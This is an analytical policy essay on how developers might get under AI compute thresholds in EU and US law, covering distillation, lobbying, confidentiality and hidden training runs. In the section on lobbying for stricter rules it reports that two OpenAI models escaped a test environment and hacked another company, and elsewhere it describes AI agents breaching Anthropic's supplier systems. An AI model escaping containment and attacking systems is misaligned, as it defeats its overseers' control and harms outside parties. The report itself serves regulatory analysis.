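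A tenfold reduction seems too blunt. Most of the evidence for it comes from models far smaller than today's, and one of the cited comparisons found a saving of 60%, which would justify only a 2.5-fold reduction. Regulating the students of large teachers is more direct, but it would cover many modest models, because developers routinely distil large models into cheaper ones. Epoch AI cites Meta, which trained the smaller Llama 4 models with the help of a larger one, Behemoth. The Commission took neither approach and chose instead to exclude the teacher's training.

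Model expansion means adding new, untrained parameters to an existing model and then training the larger version. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves between 20% and 76% of the compute needed to train a model of that size from scratch. A developer could once have argued that the two rounds of training were separate, but the EU and California now appear to count both. If so, expansion helps a developer stay under a threshold only by making training more efficient. To offset that gain, Pistillo and Villalobos would halve the threshold for expanded models, or cut it by about four-fifths if legislators wanted to be cautious. There seems to be little reason for the law to single out this technique, since developers regularly find new ways to save compute.

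The last gap is inference, the computing a model does when it answers a question. A developer can train a smaller model and use more compute on each answer. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute per answer can make up for about 100 times less training compute. They propose converting the extra inference into an equivalent amount of training compute, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that used 1,000 times the usual compute per answer would count as a 10^26 FLOP model.

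No law does this, and such a rule would be hard to apply. A model might cross the threshold after release because somebody changed a setting that controls how much compute it uses per answer. Pistillo and Villalobos also point out that using more compute per answer raises the cost of every answer, which makes it an expensive way to avoid regulation.

A developer can combine several models without merging their parameters. In *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, Harned describes a system in which six openly available models shared their answers and together outscored GPT-4o on an automated test. The Commission adds up compute when a developer merges models' parameters, but this system kept each model's parameters separate.

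Epoch AI doubts that anyone understands these techniques well enough to weight each one correctly. Its essay suggests better research on compute measures, more testing of what models can do, and rules that apply to particular uses of AI or to whole companies. Google has an obvious interest in how regulators count compute, but weighting these techniques is still difficult. Pistillo and Villalobos note that their estimates come from experiments designed for other purposes.

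### Five cases

| Case | Under the EU AI Act | Under the three state laws | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| Distilling from a larger model | Disputed | Probably lawful, but the teacher still counts | Disputed |
| Keeping a model internal or off the EU market | Lawful if the model really stays out of the EU; internal use is disputed | Lawful, but most duties still apply | Disputed |
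| Dividing stages between affiliates | Compute probably still counts as one total | Unclear | Disputed |
| Filing a false total | Unlawful | No total to file, but hiding a covered model is unlawful | Unlawful |

A developer that trains a smaller model, stopping at 9 × 10^25 FLOP to stay out of California's law, has done nothing wrong, whatever its motive. It has actually used less compute, just as a bank customer with only $9,000 to deposit is not structuring. The same is true at 9 × 10^24 FLOP in the EU, although the Commission can still designate a model below the threshold that is as capable as the most advanced models.

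**Distilling from a larger model.** In the EU, lawyers have read the guidelines against the developer, even though the exclusion for parent models seems to settle the matter in the developer's favour. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a smaller version still counts as a general-purpose model if the larger one it came from met the test. That comment is about the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, at which basic documentation duties begin. Applied at 10^25 FLOP, the same reasoning would bring many distilled models under the stricter rules. The Commission's broad idea of a model, which includes everything a provider develops "downstream" of a large pre-training run, gives this reasoning some support.

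Harned considers a company that trains a teacher model above 10^25 FLOP, keeps it out of the EU and sells only the student there. This might fail even if the student's compute is below the threshold, because the Act also covers models whose capabilities match those of the most advanced ones. The company would still benefit, because the Act presumes such capabilities only above the threshold, where the provider has to prove otherwise.

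Under the state laws, a company that owns a teacher model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP is a frontier developer, whether or not it releases the model. Distillation could exempt the company from publishing a transparency report on the student model, but not from the duties that apply to the company as a whole.

**Keeping a model internal or off the EU market.** The AI Act doesn't apply to a model that nobody supplies or uses in the EU. A developer that sells a model elsewhere must exclude the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", or it may become responsible when a customer builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU.

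Internal use is harder to classify. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model counts as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A model that runs part of a service for European customers would probably be covered, but one that only helps researchers build the next model might not be, because the Act exempts models used for research and development before they reach the market.

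Secrecy helps less in the United States, where a large developer's company-wide duties apply whether or not it releases a model. If the developer doesn't release the model outside the company, it delays only the transparency report.

**Dividing stages between affiliates.** Suppose one subsidiary pre-trains a model with 7 × 10^25 FLOP and a sister company adds 5 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning. In the EU, the split should make no difference. The Commission counts work done on a provider's behalf, and its more lenient rule for outside modifiers covers only companies that are distinct from the provider and not acting for it.

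California's wording offers less protection against splitting a training run between two subsidiaries. SB 53 combines affiliates' revenue when it defines a large developer, but it defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. Each subsidiary could argue that it had not used that much. A court might well find that the parent company had trained the model through both of them, especially if the only purpose of the split was to stay under the threshold, as in *Gregory*. The case remains disputed until a court rules on it.

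A developer that knows its model has passed 10^25 FLOP but gives the Commission a lower figure is engaging in evasion and can be fined. The same is true if it knows it must notify the Commission and doesn't.

*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August 2026. The Commission may not yet be able to check the answers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which three civil-society groups argue that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims about compute.

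Developers don't file a compute total in the three states, so the violation would be failing to file a report or, in California, making a materially false statement about a model's catastrophic risks. A developer that made an honest mistake about how to count distillation would have a much easier defense than one whose internal records showed one total while its public position depended on another.

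## Do firms fear that reported information will reach competitors?

Developers seem to fear that competitors will learn what they report. A detailed compute report could reveal a model's size, the amount of data used to train it and its likely release date. But a total in FLOP reveals much less, and the known leaks of such details have come from AI companies, their staff and their suppliers, not from regulators. Developers therefore have a good reason to argue for a short report, but a much weaker reason to file a false one.

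### What a rival could learn

A compute report could consist of a single number, the total compute used. To let officials check that total, Erben and colleagues recommend that the EU's notices also include the training time, the number and type of chips, the chips' expected utilisation (the share of their top speed they are expected to achieve) and basic facts about the model's architecture.

| Item | What a rival could infer | Estimation method that needs it |
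|---|---|---|
| Parameters used per token | The cost of running the model, and so how far its price could fall | Parameter-based |
| Training tokens | How much usable data the developer has found or generated | Parameter-based |
| Number and type of chips | How much hardware the developer can devote to one model | Hardware-based |
| Utilisation | How efficiently its engineers use that hardware | Hardware-based |
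| Training time, with the date of the notice | When the model might come out | Hardware-based |

A rival cannot determine a model's size or the amount of training data from total training compute alone. Compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so 10^26 FLOP could mean 500 billion parameters and 33 trillion tokens, or a trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens. Researchers have estimated the most efficient ratio of tokens to parameters, but developers often depart from it to make a model cheaper to run.

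Utilisation is more informative. It typically falls between 20% and 60%, according to Erben and colleagues. If a company stuck at 30% learned that a rival had reached 50%, it would know that it could get two-thirds more training out of its own chips, but not how to do it.

Timing may be the most valuable information in a report, though it also goes out of date fastest. Erben and colleagues think a developer knows that a model will pass the threshold one to three weeks before final pre-training begins, and that training usually takes two to four months. A rival that saw a notice dated 1 March could therefore expect training to end between early May and late July. The unfinished American rule would have given more warning, because it covered training planned for the next six months.

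### How developers became secretive

In 2020 OpenAI published GPT-3's parameter count (175 billion), training tokens (300 billion) and training compute (3.14 × 10^23 FLOP). In March 2023 it left all three out of its GPT-4 technical report, along with the hardware and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time.

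Google made the same change within two months. It had described its 2022 model PaLM in detail, including the 6,144 chips used to train it, but withheld the size of PaLM 2.

Most developers that kept publishing such figures let anyone download their models. Meta said it trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 chips, and DeepSeek said it used 2,048 for V3. These companies have less to protect, since anyone who downloads a model can count its parameters. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still don't publish the training compute of their leading models.

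### What firms have told regulators

When the US Commerce Department proposed compute reporting in 2024, it asked for comments on how it should collect and store companies' data, according to a summary on the legal site Mondaq. CCIA, the trade association that thought the department had underestimated the paperwork, also worried about leaks. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) led with a different complaint. It saw no adequate justification for quarterly reports and asked for annual ones. (Annual reports would also be staler, and so less useful to a thief.)

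Google signed the EU's code of practice in July 2025, but Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, warned that "requirements that expose trade secrets" could discourage companies from developing and releasing models in Europe.

In California, the sharpest objection was to AB 2013, not SB 53. AB 2013 requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, including a rough number of data points. xAI sued the state over the law at the end of 2025, arguing that it would force the company to reveal trade secrets. SB 53 requires neither a data count nor a compute figure, so developers had less reason to object to it on this ground.

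Statements like these are weak evidence of how much firms fear leaks, because trade secrecy is a convenient argument against almost any disclosure rule. The companies' earlier behaviour is better evidence, because OpenAI and Google stopped publishing these details before any compute threshold existed and gave up some scientific credit by doing so.

### What the law protects

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission and everyone else who applies the Act to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. Authorities may request only what is strictly necessary, and must secure it and delete it when they no longer need it. EU officials also have a duty of professional secrecy that continues after they leave their jobs.

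The Act does require the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, so rivals may learn that a model is on it. Providers must also tell companies that build on their models how many parameters the models have, and some of those companies may be competitors. Both disclosures are subject to trade secret protections.

The American proposal would have offered similar protection. The law firm Locke Lord (2024) noted that the department would have treated everything companies submitted as confidential under section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act. An official who wilfully disclosed such information could face a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison. The president could release it only after finding that withholding it was against the interest of national defence.

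A competitor could also request the reports under the Freedom of Information Act, but the Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Until 2019, most courts required a company claiming the exemption for commercial information to show that disclosure would probably cause it substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, holding that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. Unpublished compute figures filed under a rule like the department's would easily meet that standard.

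SB 53 lets developers redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The act also exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments from California's public records law.

These rules can't stop an official from taking a job at a rival and remembering what the files contained. AI policy is a small field, and moves between employers are common. Ziosi and colleagues list one contributor to Carnegie's *Trust but Verify* who has since joined the California office that receives SB 53's incident reports, another who has joined Anthropic, and an adviser who has joined OpenAI. There is no suggestion that any of them misused information.

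### When hackers break into a regulator

Confidentiality laws also do little against hackers. In 2016, hackers exploited a flaw in EDGAR, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) system for company filings. They copied test filings that contained unpublished earnings, and traders used this information to trade before 157 earnings announcements. The SEC later put the profits at $4.1 million or more. It detected the intrusion in 2016 but did not learn until August 2017 that traders might have profited from it. It told the public the next month.

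In December 2020 the European Medicines Agency disclosed that hackers had accessed documents that Pfizer and BioNTech had submitted for approval of their Covid vaccine. A month later some of the documents, partly altered, appeared online, where any competitor could read them. In 2023 hackers whom Microsoft linked to China read the email of the US commerce secretary, whose department proposed compute reporting the following year.

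A developer therefore can't assume that a regulator will keep its filings secure. But the people who hacked the SEC wanted quick trading profits, and a large American AI company that knowingly used a stolen notice would risk prosecution and a lawsuit. Those risks would be smaller for state-backed hackers working for a foreign developer.

### What rivals can find out anyway

In July 2023, about four months after OpenAI released GPT-4 without disclosing its specifications, the chip industry newsletter SemiAnalysis published what it said were the main ones. OpenAI never confirmed these figures, but they can be used to estimate the model's compute in both of the usual ways.

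The newsletter put GPT-4 at about 280 billion parameters in use per token and 13 trillion training tokens. Six times the product of these numbers gives 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The newsletter also reported about 25,000 chips, each with a top speed of 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP per second, running for 90 to 100 days at 32% to 36% utilisation. The midpoints of those ranges also give 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. This match may not confirm the figures, since someone may have calculated one set from the other.

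Google did not disclose PaLM 2's size or the amount of training data when it announced the model in May 2023. About a week later, CNBC reported from internal documents that PaLM 2 had 340 billion parameters and that Google had trained it on 3.6 trillion tokens, which implies about 7.3 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute.

Outsiders can often make a fair estimate of a model's training compute without a leak, as Epoch AI did for its count of models above the EU threshold. Erben and colleagues cite earlier research in which hardware-based and parameter-based estimates generally agreed to within a factor of two, even when the researchers had to guess some of the inputs. A rival that can make such an estimate would probably gain little from learning the exact total.

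A breakdown of compute by training stage would be more useful to competitors. DeepSeek used roughly 20% of R1's compute for post-training to improve the model's reasoning. A rival deciding how much compute to use for reinforcement learning would like to know the same figure for OpenAI or Anthropic.

Thieves have usually stolen secrets of this kind from the companies themselves. A federal grand jury indicted Google engineer Linwei Ding for stealing the company's AI trade secrets, allegedly while secretly working for two Chinese technology companies, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026. The stolen files described Google's chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together, information far more useful to a competitor than a utilisation rate.

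In October 2026 police arrested an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding an audio recorder in a conference room (ABC News, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, 2026). OpenAI said it had no sign that the engineer had improperly accessed its model parameters, source code or customer data. The criminal complaint contains no explanation of what the recordings were for.

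Later that month Cathedral, a security startup, announced that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours through other companies' sales, personnel and IT software. Anthropic's vulnerability disclosure programme allowed outside testing, but the company complained that Cathedral hadn't disclosed all of its testing. Cathedral said it had reached meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models, according to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026). Anthropic confirmed limited access but said the agents never reached its source code or its models' parameters. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that Anthropic also said Cathedral had first spent days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. If so, the suppliers' software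 was easier to break into than Anthropic's. Tom's Hardware also partly blamed suppliers' tools for a breach earlier in 2026, in which unauthorized users reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos model.

Rivals can also get information by hiring a firm's employees. In July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI over trade secrets for hardware devices. According to Fortune (2026), Apple alleged that an engineer who had left for OpenAI kept access to Apple's file servers through a software bug. OpenAI told Fortune that it had "no interest in other companies' trade secrets".

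This record is lopsided partly because regulators have held few compute reports that could leak. Even so, a false filing would protect a developer only from a leak at the regulator, because the true figures would still be in the developer's own messages, budgets and engineering logs.

There seems to be no published estimate of what such a leak would cost. If a developer faced a 1% chance of a leak that would cost it $50 million, the expected loss would be $500,000, which is small compared with a $300 million training run. The expected loss would be much larger if a report exposed a new training method, but a compute total wouldn't reveal one.

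### Reporting chips instead of parameters

A regulator can reduce the risk further by collecting less information. In a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues compared how much developers would disclose under each method of estimating compute. The parameter-based method requires details of the architecture and the size of the dataset, which developers may regard as proprietary. The hardware-based method uses figures such as utilisation, which may also be confidential but which the researchers consider typically less sensitive. They mainly recommend the hardware-based method for regulation.

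The study also advises regulators to consider accepting averages for the whole cluster instead of a log for every chip. Its reason is that a cluster of 100,000 chips has a hardware failure about every 30 minutes. Averages also reveal less about how a developer runs its machines.

Hardware totals show how much computing took place, but not what it was for. If a developer trains a model while using the same chips for work that the Commission doesn't count, such as a failed experiment, the developer can't easily separate the two. Erben and colleagues therefore advise against excluding particular techniques.

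They also recommend that developers report both estimates, because a mismatch can expose a false total, but this would mean disclosing the sensitive details again. The AI Act already requires most providers to document their models' architecture, parameters and training data, and to give this documentation to the AI Office on request. As a compromise, the AI Office could accept a hardware-based total in the routine notice and request the parameter and token counts only when that total looks wrong.

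## Is it easier to change a threshold than to evade it?

A large AI company that dislikes a compute threshold can try to change the law instead of breaking it. Lobbying is legal, it costs less than splitting a large training run, and a successful change benefits the company with every later model. It seems to have worked in the United States, where industry pressure between 2024 and 2026 helped to cut the fines and duties that come with crossing 10^26 FLOP, although legislators did not change the threshold itself. But lobbying is slow, and by the end of 2026 voters had turned against much of what the industry was paying for.

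### How California's bill shrank

SB 1047, the California bill of 2024, would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) summarizes its terms. Developers would have needed a safety protocol and a way to shut the model down before they began training, and an outside auditor afterwards. Operators of computing clusters would have had to check whether customers meant to train a covered model. If a model caused serious harm, the fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the compute used to train it, which is $30 million for a model trained with $300 million of compute.

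OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Eight of California's members of Congress also intervened, a move that *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) calls unusual. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same threshold.

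SB 53 became weaker as it went through the legislature. In July 2025 an Assembly committee added yearly audits, to begin in 2030, and a revenue threshold of $100 million to spare startups. By September legislators had removed the audits, raised the revenue threshold to $500 million, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and made companies' reports on the internal use of their models confidential. The committee's September analysis lists these among changes made "to address opposition concerns".

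It is harder to say who asked for each change. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told the committee that the amendments followed intensive work with "stakeholders including the administration", according to a CalMatters hearing transcript. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade groups CCIA and TechNet wanted lower penalties and 60 days to correct a violation. They got a lower fine but not the 60 days. They also objected to the revenue test, arguing that a small company can build a dangerous model too. Legislators raised it anyway.

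In its August 2025 *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation*, OpenAI instead urged California not to duplicate the safety frameworks of the federal government and allied countries. Transformer reported in *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wanted developers that met looser federal or international guidelines to be exempt from the state's rules. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, suspected that the real aim was to "make the number of bills go down". The final act contains only a narrow version of the idea, which lets California's emergency office accept a federal standard for incident reporting in place of the state's if it is at least as strict.

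### How New York's law came to match it

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. According to City & State New York (2025), Governor Kathy Hochul opened negotiations by proposing to replace it with a nearly verbatim copy of California's SB 53. Legislators secured a shorter deadline for incident reports than California's and a new office to run the scheme. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), Hochul signed the original text in December on condition that legislators pass the agreed amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to a clash between technology industry pressure and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules.

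| Text | Compute threshold | Financial test | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed September 2024 | 10^26 | Over $100 million to train | 10% of the model's compute cost; 30% for repeat violations |
| SB 53, July 2025 | 10^26 | None, then $100 million in revenue | Unspecified, later $10 million |
| SB 53, signed September 2025 | 10^26 | $500 million in revenue, for the heavier duties | $1 million |
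| RAISE Act, passed June 2025 | 10^26 | Over $100 million in compute | $10 million; $30 million for repeat violations |
| RAISE Act, amended March 2026 | 10^26 | $500 million in revenue, for the heavier duties | $1 million; $3 million for repeat violations |

One change in New York did affect which models count. The original act also covered models that a developer made by distilling a larger one, according to the National Law Review. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final definition of a covered model follows California's, which doesn't mention distillation. By adopting that definition, New York seems to have dropped its safeguard against distillation, the most useful lawful way of staying under a threshold. There is no sign that any company asked for this change in particular.

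### The European threshold

In Europe, lobbying probably affected whether there was a threshold at all. The European Parliament's draft of June 2023 had none, and placed duties on every developer of a foundation model (a large model that others can adapt to many uses). In November, France, Germany and Italy proposed relying on codes of conduct instead. The French developer Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha had been lobbying against binding rules. The compromise in December put light duties on all general-purpose models and kept the heavier ones for those above 10^25 FLOP. GPT-4 was above that threshold and no European model seems to have been, so European developers avoided the heavier duties at first.

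The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) explains that the package postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for products with AI safety components to August 2028. Raposo, who thinks the Act overregulates, considers these changes more cosmetic than real. The package did not change the threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

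### Who can move a threshold without a new law

Article 51(3) lets the Commission change the EU's threshold without an omnibus, by a delegated act that takes effect unless the Parliament or the member states object within a few months. Erben and colleagues advised the Commission to raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, because the present one covers too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They also advised it to review the threshold twice a year. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would exempt most of the 30 or so models that Epoch AI had counted by September 2025. At The Future Society's estimate of about €1 million per model, the industry would save up to €30 million, and each company would save much less.

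Erben and colleagues also discuss a threshold that moves automatically, such as one set at a tenth of the largest known training run. This would give developers a reason to time their announcements, which they could do without making a false statement. Suppose the largest known run is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which puts the threshold at 5 × 10^25, and a developer has just finished a run four times as large. If it announces the run, the threshold rises to 2 × 10^26 and its mid-sized models are no longer covered. If it stays quiet for six months, its smaller rivals remain covered during that time.

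California, by contrast, decided against giving regulators this power. SB 1047 would have let a new state board change which models the law covered. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General redefine a "large developer" by regulation from 2027. The final act leaves the decision to the legislature, which the Department of Technology advises each year.

This makes the threshold hard to lower as well as raise, which probably suits developers. As algorithms improve, companies will be able to train increasingly capable models below a fixed threshold. A company that trains just below 10^26 FLOP only needs to block an update, which is usually easier than passing a bill.

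President Trump made the fastest change without a legislature, by revoking Biden's executive order on the first day of his new term. His party's platform had promised to repeal it.

### What AI firms spend on politics

Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, a record, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). The older technology companies spend the most. Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying across all subjects in the third quarter of 2026, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

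Specialist AI developers are catching up in lobbying spending. Anthropic spent $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), and $1.97 million in the second, according to Issue One's *Lobbying disclosures reveal Big Tech spends more than $226,000 per day*. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts federal lobbying by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $37 million since the start of 2024, half of it in 2026.

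Election spending is larger. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI companies and their leaders and investors had given more than $180 million to super PACs and to groups that hide their donors. Super PACs are American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. Meta separately set aside $65 million for state elections, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*.

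The next table compares some of these sums with the roughly $1.5 million that testing, evaluating and documenting one model above 10^26 FLOP might cost. The rows overlap because the super PACs spent money that the donors gave them.

| Spending | Amount | Equivalent in models' compliance costs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's federal lobbying, first half of 2026 | $3.6 million | 2 |
| Federal lobbying by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia since 2024 | $37 million | 25 |
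| AI super PACs' spending on congressional races, 2026 cycle | $79 million | 53 |
| Donations to AI-linked political groups before the 2026 election | $180 million | 120 |

No company would spend this much just to escape the current duties, because complying would be cheaper and rivals would share the benefit of any change it paid for. The same lobbyists also work on chip exports, copyright, data centres and government contracts, and some of the money supports stricter rules.

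Companies have the most reason to lobby against a threshold when crossing it brings a ban. A company that stood to lose $3 billion in profit from one prohibited model could justify $100 million of political spending if that spending reduced the chance of the ban by just over three percentage points. Such a strict rule would also make evasion attractive, but lobbying carries no risk of prosecution.

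### Federal pre-emption and the 2026 elections

A federal law that overrode state AI laws would remove all three American thresholds. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the New York law is in tension with the administration's push for a single federal law. Congress doesn't appear to have passed such a law as of December 2026.

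The largest AI super PAC network, Leading the Future, favours light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the network began in August 2025 with about $100 million. Its main donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

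Leading the Future and Public First fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost the June primary, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not get a friendlier candidate.

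*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that by late October the industry's super PACs were changing tactics in response to a bipartisan backlash. In November Democrats won both houses of Congress. Leading the Future's largest bet on a competitive race was $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. The candidate lost to Democrat Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her opponent "Data Center Darline". *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that most of the money the crypto and AI industries spent on competitive races backed losing candidates.

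These results don't prove that the money was useless. Most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, but that may reflect a bad year for Republicans more than anything about AI. Leading the Future also spent most of its general-election money on safe seats, presumably to win goodwill from future members of Congress. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already concluded in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

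### When large firms ask for stricter rules

Some large developers have lobbied for rules that bind them. Anthropic supported SB 53, and Dario Amodei has since called for federal legislation that goes much further. In August 2026 OpenAI became the first major developer to ask California to strengthen the act (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and testing, and to require developers to monitor those models for serious incidents.

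The request came a month after two of OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked another company. The incident triggered no duty under SB 53. OpenAI may have expected tougher rules anyway and wanted to help write them. It defined the incidents narrowly, and the changes it proposed would not make developers disclose their compute. But they would add duties before a model's release, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that large firms always lobby for less regulation. OpenAI has also called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop.

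Critics have a less generous explanation, regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to serve its own interests. Large firms can spread the cost of compliance over more revenue, so they may welcome rules that burden smaller rivals. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using "fear-mongering" to do this. Amodei replied that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue from its main duties, and that startups are among Anthropic's most important customers.

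Amodei's argument is the more convincing one for the present thresholds. Another $1.5 million will not deter a rival that can pay hundreds of millions of dollars for a training run, and smaller companies mostly fall outside the laws. The trade groups that opposed SB 53 even complained that it was too easy on small developers. The charge would be more serious against a licensing system, where an established company with a large legal staff and friends in government could get approval sooner than a newcomer.

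Large firms can also gain from rules that bind all of them. Anthropic told California's legislators that SB 53 would formalize what it and many competitors already did, and that without the bill developers might cut back on safety work to compete. A company that already pays for testing loses little when the law requires it, and gains if a rival has to start. Such a company also has reason to want its rivals' hidden training runs exposed.

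### When lobbying cannot replace evasion

Lobbying takes too long to help with a training run that is already under way. The RAISE Act's amendments became law nine months after the legislature passed the original, even with the governor pushing for them. The EU took about seven months to agree on its omnibus. Final pre-training usually takes two to four months, so a company that crosses a threshold already in force has to comply or break the law.

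A developer that lobbies to change a threshold also has to win in several places. A change to New York's law would not affect California's or the EU's, and even a federal law that overrode all three state laws would leave the EU's threshold in place. The developer could keep its models out of Europe, but it would lose a very large market to save about a million euros per model.

Public attention makes it harder for AI firms to get concessions. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026, according to Stan. Wiener now says that Newsom should have signed the broader bill, because the narrower one he signed did not cover the first serious incidents. A legislator who proposed a higher threshold now would have to explain why.

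Evasion is therefore most tempting if several governments suddenly impose a strict rule together, perhaps after an accident that angers the public. A company could then face a ban or a long delay, with no chance of changing the law before its competitors moved ahead.

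## Would investors, auditors or boards notice a hidden training run?

Most investors, auditors and directors probably would not notice a hidden training run. Its cost would appear in the developer's accounts, but only as a small part of the cost of chips that the company also uses for other work. Investors don't see those costs for each model, and financial auditors have no duty to check a compute total. Directors could ask for a total, but they would depend on managers to provide it. The safety evaluators who began working inside Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 have a better chance of noticing, but so far none seems to have the task of accounting for all of a company's compute, and both companies can restrict what the evaluators publish.

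### What the accounts show

Companies listed on American stock exchanges file audited annual reports with the SEC. The reports show how much a company spent on buildings, chips and other equipment (capital expenditure), how much it spent on research, and what it owes under leases. They don't show how many FLOP the company used, or which model used which equipment. Meta's report for 2025 shows about $72 billion of capital expenditure, and Alphabet's about $91 billion. A $300 million training run would equal about 0.4% of Meta's figure.

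Even that comparison overstates how easy a run is to spot, because a company buys chips once and uses them for years. A developer that trains a model on 30,000 chips for 100 days would typically use just over 10^26 FLOP. If each chip cost $40,000, including its share of the servers and network, the cluster would have cost $1.2 billion. Meta spreads the cost of its servers over five and a half years, and at that rate 100 days of use would add about $60 million to the company's expenses. The electricity and the engineers' pay would appear elsewhere in the accounts, combined with the power bills and salaries for the company's other work.

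An investor who knew a company's total spending on research compute would still not know what it had trained. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and that most of it went to experiments rather than the final training of released models. Spending on a large undeclared model could easily look like spending on experiments.

Private companies publish much less. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were private at the start of 2026, although the press reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, had similar plans and bought xAI that February, so its accounts now combine xAI's costs with those of its rockets and satellites. A company that lists its shares must publish audited accounts and describe its main contracts and risks, but it doesn't have to give compute figures for each model.

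Outsiders sometimes learn about a private developer from its listed partners. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI and records a share of its losses. In the quarter to September 2025, that share reduced Microsoft's net income by $3.1 billion, which implied that OpenAI had lost roughly $10 billion in three months. Investors could see from this how fast OpenAI was spending, but not which models it was spending the money on.

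### Who controls the chips?

An investor might also add up a developer's chips and compare their capacity with the training it has declared. Leases make this harder, and so do off-balance-sheet vehicles, which are separate legal entities that hold assets or debts to keep them out of the parent company's accounts. Enron and several banks used such vehicles to conceal risks, but they are also an ordinary way to pay for expensive buildings.

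In October 2025 Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl Capital set up a joint venture to build Hyperion, a data-centre campus in Louisiana costing about $27 billion. Funds managed by Blue Owl own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%. Most of the money came from investors who bought bonds. Meta manages construction and will rent the campus for an initial four years, with options to extend. If Meta leaves during the first 16 years and the campus has lost too much value, Meta must cover the shortfall up to a limit.

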